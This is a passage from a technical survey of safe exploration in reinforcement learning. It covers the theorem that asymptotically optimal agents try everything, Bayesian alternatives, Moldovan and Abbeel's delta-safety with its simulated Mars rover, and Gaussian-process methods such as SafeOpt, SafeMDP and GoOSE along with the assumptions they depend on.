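An agent is weakly asymptotically optimal if the average of this gap over all steps so far tends to zero. Such an agent can keep making serious mistakes forever, as long as the fraction of steps on which it makes them tends to zero. Suppose one action always earns 1, another always earns 0, and the agent chooses the worse action only at steps 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and so on. Its average gap tends to zero, but with a discount factor of 0.9 the gap is at least 0.1 at each of those steps, so the agent does not meet the strong definition.

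Both definitions compare the agent with the best policy *from its current history*. If the agent has entered a trap, the best policy from there does no better, so the gap is zero. Lattimore and Hutter pointed out that an agent would count as optimal even if it deliberately walked into an inescapable "hell", and they thought this was probably unavoidable when environments are not ergodic.

They also proved that no deterministic policy can be strongly asymptotically optimal, at least when the discount weights are computable. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019), in *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, found a randomised policy that has this property, provided the agent does not plan further and further ahead over time. A randomised agent can, for example, explore with probability $1/t$ at step $t$, which falls to zero slowly enough that the agent never stops exploring.

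### Why such an agent tries everything

Asymptotic optimality is a modest aim, since it requires only that the agent eventually do as well as it can from wherever it has ended up. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, proved that even this aim is dangerous. Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), had already stated informally that an agent either falls into a trap or is not asymptotically optimal, because asymptotic optimality requires exploring every trap in case there is treasure inside.

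The theorem's only condition on the true environment is the No Heaven Assumption, which requires that the agent's value never come arbitrarily close to 1. The agent can therefore never expect permanent near-perfect rewards, though it can receive occasional perfect ones. For example, if the best available policy earns 1 on every second step and 0 otherwise, its value with a discount factor of 0.9 never rises above 0.53. The assumption is there because an agent already in "heaven", with near-perfect rewards from then on, would have nothing better to look for and could safely stop exploring.

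The main step is the "Try Everything" lemma. It applies to any situation that a computer program could recognise, any deterministic policy that a program could carry out, and any number of steps $m$. If the situation arises infinitely often, a strongly asymptotically optimal agent will, with probability 1, follow that policy for $m$ steps from that situation infinitely often.

To illustrate the proof, consider a helicopter that keeps returning to 50 metres above the ground, where the behaviour is cutting the rotor's power for one step. Suppose, contrary to the lemma, that the agent does this exactly three times in total.

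1. Imagine a rival environment that behaves exactly like the real one until the agent cuts the power at 50 metres for the fourth time. From then on, every reward is 1. The rival is computable, so the agent's guarantee has to hold there too.
2. The agent never makes the fourth attempt, so it would see the same things, with the same probabilities, in the real environment and in the rival. It therefore behaves identically in both.
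3. By the No Heaven Assumption, the agent's value stays below 1 by some fixed margin.
4. In the rival, however, cutting the power once more would have a value of 1. Each time the helicopter is at 50 metres, the agent falls short of the best policy by at least that margin.
5. This happens infinitely often, so the gap does not tend to zero in the rival environment. The agent is not strongly asymptotically optimal after all.

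Cohen and colleagues extend the proof to behaviours lasting several steps by induction on $m$. They mention that one of them wondered as a child whether he could fly if he jumped from high enough. He thought it unlikely and never tried, but it bothered him that he might be missing out on something wonderful for the rest of his life. An asymptotically optimal agent would have to jump to find out whether it could fly.

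### Destroyed or incapacitated

Cohen and colleagues use the lemma to prove that if a strongly asymptotically optimal agent acts in an environment that satisfies the No Heaven Assumption, then with probability 1 every event $E$ either happens or becomes inaccessible. They call $E$ accessible infinitely often if some recognisable situation keeps recurring from which following a fixed programmable policy for a fixed number of steps $k$ causes $E$ with probability greater than a fixed $\varepsilon > 0$. Otherwise, $E$ becomes inaccessible.

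If $E$ stays accessible, the lemma implies that the agent makes infinitely many attempts at the behaviour that might cause it. The probability that $E$ has not happened after $n$ separate attempts is at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n$, which tends to zero as $n$ grows. With $\varepsilon$ at 1 in 1,000, this bound is about 0.7 per cent after 5,000 attempts. A similar theorem holds for a weakly asymptotically optimal agent, but it requires the situation to take up a positive share of the agent's time, not just recur forever.

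The title comes from taking $E$ to be the agent's own destruction. Cohen and colleagues deliberately leave "destroyed" undefined. It could mean that all later rewards are 0, that the agent's actions no longer affect what it observes, or whatever a given person would call destruction. The theorem holds for each of these meanings, and also if $E$ is an injury to a bystander.

An agent is "incapacitated" once it would have no lasting opportunity to destroy itself, even if it tried. For a person or an autopilot, this would normally imply a severe loss of abilities. An autopilot that cannot crash the aircraft under any circumstances, for example, has probably lost control of it.

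### A Bayesian agent that gives up exploring

One response is to drop asymptotic optimality and build a Bayesian agent, which weighs the benefits of exploration against its risks. The agent starts with a prior, which assigns a probability to each world-model (a hypothesis about what the agent will observe after each action). It updates these probabilities as it learns and maximises its expected reward. The best-known theoretical example is AIXI, Hutter's idealised agent whose prior covers all computable environments. AIXI is not asymptotically optimal, and it may stop exploring.

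Cohen and colleagues give a small example of this. Action 0 always gives a reward of 0.5. Action 1 gives no reward before some unknown step $i$ and a reward of 1 from that step onwards. The agent assigns a probability of 1/2 to the hypothesis that action 1 never gives a reward, and $\frac{1}{2(i+1)(i+2)}$ to each possible starting step $i = 0, 1, 2, \dots$ The discount factor is 0.9.

An agent that never tries action 1 has a value of 0.5. Suppose it tries action 1 once, at step 0. With probability 1/4, action 1 already pays, and the agent can earn 1 forever. Otherwise it loses one step's reward and returns to action 0, for a value of $0.9 \times 0.5 = 0.45$. The total is

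$$0.25 \times 1 + 0.75 \times 0.45 = 0.5875,$$

which is more than 0.5, so the agent should explore.

Now suppose the agent tries action 1 at step 100 and receives nothing. This rules out every starting step up to 100, and the probability that action 1 never pays rises to 102/103. Even if a further attempt were certain to succeed in all the remaining cases, its value would be at most

$$\tfrac{102}{103} \times 0.45 + \tfrac{1}{103} \times 1 \approx 0.455.$$

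This is less than 0.5, so the agent takes action 0 forever. If action 1 starts giving reward at step 1,000, the agent never finds out and loses half the attainable reward from then on. Cohen and colleagues consider it reasonable to stop exploring, given what happens to agents that keep exploring.

When Cohen described the result on LessWrong, in *Curiosity Killed the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, Wei Dai asked in the comments why the paper did not just recommend Bayesian agents. Cohen answered that how much such an agent explores depends entirely on its prior, and that almost any policy is optimal under some prior. Leike's thesis shows that a "dogmatic" prior can stop an agent from exploring at all. In one of its examples, an agent that could learn to predict a sequence of bits gets only a third of them right, which is worse than guessing. An overconfident prior could also lead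 an agent into a trap. A Bayesian agent's safety therefore depends on an assumption about the environment, which its designers have expressed as a prior.

### How far the theorem reaches

The theorem does not establish when anything will go wrong. As Leike stresses in his thesis, asymptotic optimality ignores any finite number of steps, so an agent could sit idle for a million years before it starts exploring and still satisfy the definition. A helicopter flown by an asymptotically optimal agent might complete its working life undamaged. The theorem is better read as a warning that proving an agent eventually acts optimally in every computable environment also proves that it will try everything, at least where there is no heaven.

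The result depends heavily on including "every computable environment", even one as bizarre as the rival environment in the proof. Nobody seriously believes that a fourth power cut at 50 metres will bring perfect rewards forever. A commenter on Cohen's post objected that people know the laws of physics will not change tomorrow, so they don't need to explore this exhaustively. Cohen replied that people are only fairly sure of this, and that more realistic kinds of uncertainty still force a choice between giving up knowledge and risking destruction.

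The objection succeeds against the lemma, whose proof fails if the agent may dismiss far-fetched hypotheses. But it doesn't defeat Kosoy's argument, which needs only two environments, both of them plausible. For example, a new drug might either cure or kill the patient. Excluding far-fetched hypotheses helps only if it also excludes one of the two plausible ones.

"Incapacitated" is also less alarming than it sounds, because it includes cases where the agent has lost no real ability. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that nobody would call a chess program incapacitated for being unable to destroy itself, and that destruction could become inaccessible for obscure reasons that have nothing to do with ability. Suppose engineers fit the helicopter with a system that never fails to override the agent near the ground. The agent can no longer crash, so by this definition it is incapacitated, yet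 it may fly perfectly well. The theorem therefore does not rule out outside protection, but the engineers need to know enough about the environment to build it.

In a summary for the *Alignment Newsletter*, a digest of AI safety research, Rohin Shah thought destruction was unlikely to become physically impossible, so he expected the agent to be destroyed eventually. He agreed that an agent which must never violate a constraint needs a mentor who already satisfies it, but he argued that some exploration can still be safe. An agent with a good model that it has reason to trust can look for actions whose results are uncertain but which it is confident will do no permanent damage. He compared this to trying an unfamiliar dish, which he may not like but is quite sure will not kill him.

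Shah's reply is compatible with the theorem. An agent that explores in this way never tests actions it considers possibly fatal, so it gives up asymptotic optimality and may permanently miss some rewards. It also needs a trustworthy model before it starts exploring. In Kosoy's example, the agent cannot learn any model before its first action, and a diner's confidence that the food is not poisonous comes largely from other people, some of whom learned by being poisoned.

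### Assumptions that restore guarantees

Plaut and colleagues sort the assumptions that make useful theorems possible into three groups: that all errors are recoverable, that the agent has prior knowledge, and that the agent has outside help.

Recoverability is the most common. Besides resets and ergodicity, Plaut and colleagues include in this group the practice of measuring regret from the agent's present position, because it treats past errors as if they did not matter. *Thompson Sampling is Asymptotically Optimal in General Environments* (2016) gives a precise condition for environments that need not be MDPs:

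$$\sup_{\pi}\left|\mathbb{E}^{\pi^*_{\nu}}_{\nu}\left[V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right] - \mathbb{E}^{\pi}_{\nu}\left[V^*_{\nu}(h_{<t})\right]\right| \to 0 \ \text{ as } t \to \infty.$$

Suppose one agent has acted optimally up to step $t$ and another has followed the worst possible policy. If the difference between their prospects at step $t$ vanishes as $t$ grows, and the discount weights meet some mild conditions, then any agent whose expected gap from the best policy tends to zero also has sublinear regret.

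Under ordinary discounting, this condition is stricter than ergodicity. Suppose that after any mistake, a robot spends ten steps without reward before returning to a place where every step earns 1. With a discount factor of 0.9, those ten steps account for 65 per cent of the value available from that point, however late the mistake occurs, so the loss never vanishes. Ergodic environments with finitely many states do satisfy the condition if the agent looks further ahead over time, because any fixed delay then matters less and less.

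*On the Possibility of Learning in Reactive Environments with Arbitrary Dependence* (2008) considers what an agent can achieve when early mistakes are permanent. In environments that meet certain stability conditions, some policy earns a long-run average reward at least as high as what remains attainable after the worst possible history. In the "Heaven or Hell" problem, this guarantees only the reward available in Hell.

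Cohen and colleagues warn that a false assumption of recoverability (ergodicity) is unusually dangerous. An algorithm that wrongly assumes noise follows a bell curve often does only slightly worse as a result, but one that wrongly assumes ergodicity may fail catastrophically because it ignores the possibility of catastrophe.

Even if an environment contains traps, an agent with enough prior knowledge can avoid them. Some of the papers that Plaut and colleagues cite assume that the agent knows from the start exactly which actions are unsafe. Others assume that it has a completely safe policy and periodic resets. The rover theorem of Murali and colleagues also assumes prior knowledge, which lets the rover rule out an environment in which the next location is a cliff. A suitable restriction on the possible environments can also ensure that a Bayesian agent performs well. *Self-Optimizing and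 Pareto-Optimal Policies in General Environments based on Bayes-Mixtures* proves that if a single policy can approach the best average reward in every environment of a class, the Bayesian policy for that class does so too. Ergodic MDPs form such a class, but environments A and B do not.

Kosoy does not think prior knowledge is a demanding requirement, since people already have it for any task a person can do. Getting it into the agent is difficult because much of it is intuitive and hard to specify formally.

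Outside help avoids this problem because a mentor can show the agent what to do without explaining why. In Kosoy's two environments, one correct answer from the mentor is enough. Kosoy proves regret bounds for agents that can ask for help, as do Plaut and colleagues. Cohen and colleagues follow their negative theorem with an agent called Mentee, which leaves all its exploration to a mentor. But the two-environment argument also applies to the mentor, who must already know which action leads to the trap.

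## Can safety be defined as being able to return?

Moldovan and Abbeel required the agent to stay able to recover, rather than assuming that it could recover from any mistake. The environment may contain traps, but the agent may use only policies that will probably leave it able to return to where it started. They compare this to skiers avoiding a valley that has no lift to bring them back up.

### The definition

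The agent's starting state, $s_0$, is its home. The agent does not know exactly what its actions do, so it has a belief $\beta$, which assigns a probability to each possible version of the MDP, or "world". It follows an outbound policy $\pi_o$ until a random step $T$, when someone recalls it, and then switches to a return policy $\pi_r$. The outbound policy is $\delta$-safe if there is a single return policy $\pi_r$ such that

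$$\mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\,\mathbb{P}\left(\text{the agent reaches } s_0 \text{ after following } \pi_o \text{ up to step } T \text{ and then } \pi_r\right)\right] \geq \delta.$$

Here $\delta$ is the probability of safety, not of failure. It accounts for randomness in the agent's movements and the recall time, and for the agent's uncertainty about which world it is in. If the agent is recalled with probability $1-\gamma$ at each step and $\gamma = 0.999$, the recall comes after about 1,000 steps on average.

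Suppose a skier is 95 per cent sure that the valley has a working lift. If we ignore the small chance of a recall before the descent, skiing down and staying there is safe at a level of 0.9 but not at 0.98. The skier only has to be able to return, not to do so. If the agent is certain that its environment is ergodic, every policy is $\delta$-safe for every $\delta$, so the definition restricts the agent only where there may be traps.

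### Three simpler definitions that fail

Moldovan and Abbeel give a counterexample to each of three definitions that seem more natural.

One approach is to list the safe states and actions and forbid the rest. In a counterexample to this approach, two policies begin with the same action and pass through the same state, B. One then moves back and forth harmlessly and is safe at a level of 0.8. The other keeps repeating an action $c$ that can lead to a state with no exit, so it is certain to end up there eventually. Whether B is safe therefore depends on what the policy does next.

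Forbidding $c$ would be too strict. If $c$ carries a 10 per cent risk each time, using it once lowers the chance of return from 80 to 72 per cent, and using it ten times lowers it to about 28 per cent. At a safety level of 0.7, one use is acceptable but ten are not, and a list of permitted actions cannot express this limit. The objection is weaker when the result of every action is certain, because repeated visits then add no risk. Later methods that extend a known safe set, including the rover algorithm of Murali and colleagues, assume such certainty and require returnability, among other conditions, before adding a state.

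Another definition requires a way home in every likely world, but allows a different one in each. Suppose the valley has two exits, one leading to a lift and the other over a cliff, and the skier thinks either exit is equally likely to be the one with the lift. The skier knows a way home exists but not which exit it is, so any choice has a 50% chance of failing. The definition of $\delta$-safety therefore requires one return policy for all worlds. Kosoy's two environments pose the same difficulty.

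The remaining definition replaces the many possible worlds with their average. Suppose the lift either always works or is permanently broken, with equal probability. In the average model, the lift starts on half the attempts, so a skier who keeps pressing the button gets home with probability 1. In reality, the skier has a 50 per cent chance of never getting home, however often they press it. Moldovan and Abbeel criticise the method of Hans and colleagues, among others, for relying on a best estimate of the transitions without accounting for its uncertainty.

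### Why the exact problem is hard

Moldovan and Abbeel prove that working with $\delta$-safety exactly is NP-hard, meaning that an efficient method for it would also solve a large class of problems for which nobody knows an efficient algorithm. Their proof uses one of these problems, called 3SAT. It asks whether some choice of true and false for the variables makes a formula such as

$$(x \lor y \lor \neg z) \land (\neg x \lor y \lor z)$$

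true. Each bracket has three terms, and at least one term in every bracket must be true.

The proof turns the formula into an MDP. The agent leaves its home, D, for a state S and stays there until the recall. To return from S, it must pass through one row of states for each bracket, and each row has one state for each term in that bracket. The agent can leave one of these states only if the corresponding term is true; otherwise it is stuck. The agent's belief gives every combination of truth values the same probability.

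A return policy can succeed only if its route uses one term from each bracket and never relies on both a variable and its negation. Such a route exists exactly when the formula has a solution. If there is a solution, the best return policy succeeds with probability at least $1/2^m$, where $m$ is the number of variables, and if there is none, every return policy fails. Anyone who could always tell whether the trip to S is safe at a level of $1/2^m$ could therefore solve 3SAT.

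The proof shows that it is hard to check whether a given policy is $\delta$-safe. The theorem is worded as a claim that it is hard to decide whether any $\delta$-safe policy exists, but this MDP already has a perfectly safe policy, which is to stay at home. The difficulty comes from uncertainty about the transitions. In a 2011 workshop version of the paper, Moldovan and Abbeel show that the agent can solve the planning problem efficiently when it knows the transition probabilities.

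### A stricter constraint in two planning steps

This special case suggests a way to approximate the general one. The agent plans in the average model after all, but pays a penalty wherever the possible worlds disagree. If $P(s' \mid s,a)$ is the probability of moving to $s'$ in a particular world and $p(s' \mid s,a)$ is its average over the belief, the penalty is

$$\sigma(s,a) = \sum_{s'} \mathbb{E}_{\beta}\left[\min\left(0,\; P(s' \mid s,a) - p(s' \mid s,a)\right)\right].$$

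This number is zero if all worlds agree and negative otherwise. It comes from assuming the worst case, where the states that lead home in each world are the ones the agent is less likely than average to reach in that world. Moldovan and Abbeel prove that the average model with this penalty never overestimates the chance of getting home.

Suppose the lift works in 80 per cent of worlds and never in the others. The penalty for pressing the button is then −0.32. In the average model, the lift starts on 80 per cent of attempts, so the skier gets home with probability 1, after 1.25 attempts on average. The penalties add up to −0.4, which leaves a calculated chance of return of 0.6. The true chance is 0.8, so the method overestimates the probability of failure as 0.4 instead of 0.2. Moldovan and Abbeel observed the same effect in a small simulated landscape, where their explorer made a move with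 a 0.8 chance of return only if they set $\delta$ to 0.6 or lower.

The agent then plans in two steps.

1. It finds the best return policy in the penalised average model. For every state $s$, this gives a lower bound $v(s)$ on the chance of getting home from there.
2. It finds the outbound policy with the highest exploration value that satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t} \gamma^t \left((1-\gamma)\, v(s_t) + \gamma\, \sigma(s_t, a_t)\right)\right] \geq \delta.$$

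The factor $\gamma^t(1-\gamma)$ is the probability that the recall comes at time step $t$. The first step of the method is an ordinary MDP problem and the second is a constrained MDP. Both can be solved efficiently with linear programming. Every policy that meets the constraint is $\delta$-safe, though some $\delta$-safe policies do not meet it. The method works with any exploration technique that adds a reward bonus for unfamiliar actions, such as R-max.

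### A rover on a simulated Mars

Moldovan and Abbeel tested the method in a simulation of a NASA rover exploring a 2 km by 1 km area of Mars, divided into 20-metre squares. The rover could descend slopes of up to 45 degrees but climb slopes of only up to 5 degrees, so it could easily enter a crater that it could not leave. Its initial belief about the terrain came from height measurements made from orbit. As it drove, it measured the surrounding heights, less accurately at greater distances.

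The table shows how much each explorer reduced the entropy of its height map, a measure of its remaining uncertainty, in a run of 15,000 steps, and its average planning time per step.

| Safety level $\delta$ | Entropy reduction | Planning time per step |
|---|---|---|
| 0.98 | 7,680 | 5.9 seconds |
| 0.90 | 12,660 | 10.9 seconds |
| 0.70 | 35,975 | 4.6 seconds |
| No constraint | 3,214 | 1.6 seconds |

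Even at the most cautious of these levels, the rover learned more than twice as much as it did unconstrained. The unconstrained rover spent most of the run stuck in its crater, because its exploration bonus rewarded unfamiliar places whether or not there was a way out. A rover that used the average model without the penalty did just as badly, even with $\delta$ at 0.98. A level of 1 was impossible because the belief allowed for height errors of any size, so no route back was ever certain.

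The constraint also affects the order in which the agent explores. In one of the small landscapes, the agent first rejected a descent because it could see no way back up. It looked around from elsewhere, found a return path and then made the descent. In randomly generated landscapes too, the safe explorer uncovered a larger share of the map than unconstrained methods.

These results support the claim about efficiency better than the claim about safety. The entropy figures measure what the rover learned, not how often it became unable to return, so they don't show whether failures stayed within 2, 10 or 30 per cent. The Mars figures also come from a single patch of terrain. Planning took several times as long with the constraint as without it, which matters little for a rover that needs about a quarter of an hour to cover 20 metres. But Turchetta and colleagues consider the method computationally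 demanding even for small environments, because the agent must solve a large linear program at every step.

### A way home in the wrong model

The safety level is a probability under the agent's belief. If the belief is wrong, a policy with a safety level of 0.98 may fail far more often than 2 per cent of the time.

Turchetta and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated rover at the same Martian coordinates. One explorer checked only whether it could return, using a model of movement in which Mars was flat. In that model every square was reachable from every other, so the explorer crossed the rim of a crater and attempted an unsafe slope. Another explorer had a limit on steepness but did not check whether it could return, and it soon reached a place with no safe path to its next target. Turchetta and colleagues conclude that neither condition is enough alone.

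The agent's belief must also let it draw conclusions about places it has not visited. If every unseen transition were independent of what the agent had observed, the agent could learn whether a descent was reversible only by making it. Moldovan and Abbeel therefore say that safe exploration usually requires beliefs with correlated uncertainties, as when the height of one square affects the moves to and from all its neighbours.

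### Harm on a round trip

Even if the agent's belief is perfect, $\delta$-safety covers only whether the agent can return home. A delivery robot that knocks someone over and then drives back to its depot meets the requirement. García and Fernández similarly say that constrained methods, including this one, do not prevent fatal consequences in the short term.

A more detailed description of the state does not by itself solve this, because someone still has to decide which changes matter, much as someone has to define an unsafe set. If the state includes the health of everyone nearby, the robot cannot return to its starting state after injuring someone. But if it also includes battery charge and tyre wear, the robot cannot return after any trip. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) adds that a reachability test does not measure the size of an irreversible change,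 so once the starting state is out of reach, further damage does not affect the result.

The definition also sets no time limit for the return. If the model leaves out fuel, a helicopter counts as safe even when its fuel would run out before it got home. Moldovan and Abbeel note that their framework can require a return within a fixed number of steps, limit the probability of leaving a given safe set, or combine several such constraints. *Safe Stochastic Explorer* (Shinde, Hirsch and colleagues, 2026) builds a similar combination into its definition of safety for robots whose movements are partly random. A state counts as safe only if the robot has a guaranteed way back that stays within safe states.

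### The safety level over a long run

In Moldovan and Abbeel's algorithm, the agent carries out only the first action of its plan, then updates its belief and plans again with its current state as the new home. The level $\delta$ therefore applies to each plan separately, and the agent may take a fresh risk at every step. With $\delta = 0.98$, an agent that took a 2 per cent risk of an irreversible move at every step would more likely than not make one within 35 steps. The rover's run lasted 15,000 steps. Most steps may carry almost no risk, but the constraint does not guarantee this. Turchetta and colleagues likewise describe the guarantee as applying to each step, not to the whole run.

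If the home moves with the rover and the rover slides into a crater, the crater floor becomes its home, and any tour of the floor is then perfectly safe by definition. Regret measured from the agent's current position has the same weakness. With $\delta = 1$ and a correct belief, moving the home would do no harm, because an agent that could always return to its previous position could retrace its steps to the first.

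If the agent instead keeps its original home, bad luck can leave it with no policy that gets it home with probability $\delta$, and the planning problem then has no solution. In the workshop version of their paper, Moldovan and Abbeel propose that the agent should then stop exploring and maximise its chance of safety. Control engineers have the same difficulty with controllers that replan at every step. *Recursive feasibility for stochastic MPC and the rationale behind fixing flat tires* (2025) proposes relaxing the safety constraints by the smallest amount that makes a plan possible again, but leaves the probability of safety over a whole mission to future work.

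Wang and Gros (2021), in *Recursive Feasibility of Stochastic Model Predictive Control with Mission-Wide Probabilistic Constraints*, show how a controller can keep such a whole-mission guarantee while it replans. Suppose the first plan is safe for the whole mission with probability at least $S_0$. At each later step $k$, the controller works out how likely its previous plan is to stay safe from the current state to the end. It may adopt a new plan only if this probability is at least a fraction $c_k$ of the old one. For a mission of $N$ steps, they prove that

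$$\mathbb{P}(\text{the whole mission is safe}) \geq S_0 \prod_{k=1}^{N-1} c_k.$$

If every $c_k$ is 0.98, this bound falls to about 13 per cent of $S_0$ after a hundred changes of plan. For the bound to fall by only about 1 per cent over the same number of changes, each new plan has to preserve 99.99 per cent of the previous plan's chance of safety. The controller can always meet the condition by keeping its old plan, even after bad luck. But Wang and Gros assume that the controller knows the mission length and the transition probabilities in advance, and an exploring agent does not know those probabilities.

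## How can an agent extend a known safe region without leaving it?

The problem is easier if the agent knows exactly where each action leads and has to learn only which states are safe. Suppose a rover drives reliably and knows its position, but does not know how steep the ground is. It cannot safely test a slope by driving up it, but it can measure the ground where it stands, infer how steep the nearby ground is, and move there once it has strong enough evidence that the ground is safe.

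In *Safe Exploration for Optimization with Gaussian Processes* (2015), Sui, Gotovos and colleagues turned this idea into SafeOpt, an algorithm with a proof. One of their examples is therapy for spinal cord injuries, in which a clinician looks for the electrode setting that produces the strongest muscle response while avoiding painful ones. *Safe Controller Optimization for Quadrotors with Gaussian Processes* (2015) applies SafeOpt to the flight controller of a small drone, starting from one setting known to be safe. A clinician or engineer can switch from any setting to any other, but a rover has to travel between states. Turchetta and colleagues therefore extended the method to MDPs in 2016 and called it SafeMDP.

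### Predicting safety from nearby measurements

As in the rover theorem, a state $s$, here either a location or a setting, is safe if its unknown safety value $g(s)$ is at least $h$. SafeOpt and SafeMDP model $g$ with a Gaussian process, a probability distribution over functions in which the values at any finite set of points have a joint normal distribution. The kernel $k(s,s')$ gives the covariance between the values at $s$ and $s'$. This covariance usually shrinks with distance, so a measurement is informative about nearby states but nearly useless for distant ones.

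Suppose the agent has taken $t$ measurements, listed in a vector $y$, with noise variance $\lambda$. Let $K$ be the matrix of kernel values between the measured points, and $k(s)$ the vector of kernel values between $s$ and each of them. If the model's average before any data is zero, its estimate of $g(s)$ and the variance of that estimate are

$$\mu_t(s) = k(s)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} y, \qquad \sigma_t^2(s) = k(s,s) - k(s)^\top (K + \lambda I)^{-1} k(s).$$

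The agent then forms a confidence interval, $\mu_t(s) \pm b\,\sigma_t(s)$, for some multiplier $b$. Let $\ell_t(s)$ and $u_t(s)$ be its lower and upper ends.

For example, let $k(s,s) = 1$, $\lambda = 0.01$ and $h = 0$, and suppose the agent measures 0.8 at its starting point. The estimate there is 0.79 with a standard deviation of 0.10. With $b = 2$, the interval runs from 0.59 to 0.99, so the starting point looks safe. At a neighbour whose value has a correlation of 0.8 with the starting point's, the estimate is 0.63 with a standard deviation of 0.61, so the interval runs from −0.58 to 1.84. The neighbour is about 85 per cent likely to be safe under the model, but the agent cannot classify it as safe because the interval extends below $h$.

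SafeOpt extends the safe region by assuming that safety is Lipschitz continuous, meaning that it changes by at most $L$ per unit of distance. If the lower bound at the starting point is about 0.6 and $L = 1$, a neighbour 0.5 away has a value of at least $0.6 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so the agent can certify it as safe without measuring it.

### From the seed outwards

SafeMDP repeats this inference in a loop.

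1. The agent starts in a seed, $S_0$, a set of states that people already know to be safe and within which it can travel from any state to any other.
2. It takes a measurement and recalculates every interval. It keeps only the part that overlaps with earlier intervals, so its certainty never decreases.
3. It adds a state $s$ to a list of candidates if some state $s'$ in its current safe set satisfies $\ell_t(s') - L\,d(s,s') \geq h$.
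4. It admits a candidate to the safe set only if one action leads there from the current safe set and a path through other candidates leads back.
5. It looks for "expanders", safe states where a favourable measurement would certify something new. A state $s$ is an expander if $u_t(s) - L\,d(s,s') \geq h$ for some uncertified $s'$. The agent travels to the expander with the widest interval by the shortest safe path and returns to step 2.

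The loop ends when no expander remains, or when the interval at every remaining expander is narrower than a chosen accuracy $\varepsilon$. SafeOpt omits the fourth step because switching between settings requires no travel. It also measures settings that might be the best.

The return check has the same purpose as $\delta$-safety but takes much less computation, because the agent knows where its actions lead and only has to search a map for a path. In a simulation on a 120-by-70-metre area of Martian terrain, SafeMDP explored over 80 per cent of the safely reachable area in 525 iterations. A version that ignored expanders and always measured the most uncertain safe transition was also safe, but it covered only a small part of the area in the same number of iterations.

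Mapping the whole region takes unnecessary measurements if the rover only needs to reach one crater. *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning* (Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause, 2019) introduced GoOSE, an add-on for learning algorithms that ignore safety. It keeps a pessimistic set of states that the agent has certified as safe and an optimistic set of states that could still turn out to be safe. When the underlying algorithm proposes a state in the pessimistic set, the agent goes there. If the state is only in the optimistic set, the agent first takes measurements at certified states that could help show whether it is safe. If these measurements remove the state from the optimistic set, the algorithm has to propose another. In tests on maps from 16 Martian sites, GoOSE needed 30 per cent as many samples as SafeMDP to find a first safe path to a goal.

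### What the theorems guarantee

The safety theorem for SafeMDP and its proof have the same form as the later ones by Murali and colleagues. In both proofs, with probability at least $1-\delta$, all the intervals contain the true values, so every state the agent visits is safe.

The intervals are this reliable only if the multiplier is large enough. Sui and colleagues, and later Turchetta and colleagues, use

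$$b_t = \sqrt{2B^2 + 300\,\gamma_t \log^3(t/\delta)},$$

where $\gamma_t$ is the most information that $t$ measurements could give about $g$, and $B$ is an upper limit on the norm of $g$ in the kernel's "reproducing kernel Hilbert space" (RKHS). This norm measures how sharply a function varies by the standards of the kernel. A function that equals 1 at one point and −1 at another has a norm of at least 4.5 if the kernel gives the two points a correlation of 0.9, and at least 14 if the correlation is 0.99. The theorem therefore assumes two limits on how fast safety can change, $L$ and $B$, and the agent must have both before it starts. The noise must also be bounded and average out to zero.

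The second theorem guarantees completeness. Let $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ be the set of states that an agent could eventually certify from the seed as safe to reach and return from, if it could learn $g$ to within $\varepsilon$ at every state already in its safe set. With probability at least $1-\delta$, after a finite number of measurements, SafeMDP's safe set contains all of $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ and nothing outside $\bar{R}_0(S_0)$. SafeOpt is similarly guaranteed to find a setting whose value is within $\varepsilon$ of the best in $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$.

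The theorem's limit on the number of measurements is finite but can be too large to be practical. For 1,000 reachable states, an accuracy of 0.1, $\delta = 0.05$ and the noise in the example above, it is more than a trillion. The Martian simulation needed far fewer measurements, but it did not use the theorem's multiplier.

Completeness also covers only the region that the agent can reach from the seed by certified steps. Suppose a ravine separates the rover's plain from a plateau that is just as safe. From a point with a value of 0.6, and with $L = 1$, the agent can certify ground up to 0.6 away. The ravine's value is below zero, so it must be more than 0.6 away, and the plateau is farther still. Unless there is a safe route around the ravine, the rover never certifies the plateau, however precisely it measures. A clinician has the same problem with safe electrode settings beyond a painful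 range, even though nothing physically prevents a jump to them.

A better algorithm cannot overcome this limit under the same assumptions. Sui and colleagues point out that no algorithm that learns the function only to within $\varepsilon$ can establish that a state outside $\bar{R}_\varepsilon(S_0)$ is safe. Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2026) choose their measurements differently in *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, but they still look only for the best setting reachable from the seed.

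Crossing the gap requires either accepting some risk or adding protection. *Safe Bayesian Optimization for the Control of High-Dimensional Embodied Systems* (2024) accepts risk by admitting any point whose interval has an upper end above the threshold. This allows a search across separate safe regions but leads to some violations. A point that passes this test with an estimate below the threshold is more likely to be unsafe than safe under the model. *GoSafe* (2021), an extension of SafeOpt for robots, adds a backup controller that can take over during a trial.

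### When the constants are wrong

In the earlier example, the agent certified a point 0.5 away from a state with a value of 0.6 because it assumed that $L$ was 1. If the true constant is 2, the point's value may be as low as $0.6 - 2 \times 0.5 = -0.4$, so the agent could enter an unsafe state even though its interval at the first state was correct. Choosing a very large $L$ avoids this error but restricts exploration. With $L = 10$, the agent can certify only points within 0.06, and if the nearest state is farther away, it never leaves the seed.

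The norm limit $B$ is even harder to choose. Fiedler, Menn and colleagues (2024), in *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization*, reviewed the known mathematical descriptions of the norm and found none that lets an engineer turn realistic knowledge of a system into a numerical upper limit, except in trivial cases. Measurements give only a lower limit on the norm, because the function may vary more sharply between measured points than anything in the data.

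In practice, researchers have mostly ignored the theorem's multiplier, which is enormous. In the example, it exceeds 100 standard deviations, so the interval at the starting point would extend below −9 and the agent could not certify a single neighbour. In their SafeMDP experiments, Turchetta and colleagues replaced the formula with a small constant, aiming for safety at each step instead of over the whole run. They also certified states from the Gaussian process intervals alone, without $L$, and tuned the model's parameters to get both safety and satisfactory exploration. For GoOSE, Turchetta and colleagues set the multiplier to 3 and again omitted $L$, which they noted is hard to estimate for an unknown function. Fiedler and colleagues believe that every earlier implementation of SafeOpt and its variants used such shortcuts. The successful trials therefore support the shortcuts but don't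 test the theorems.

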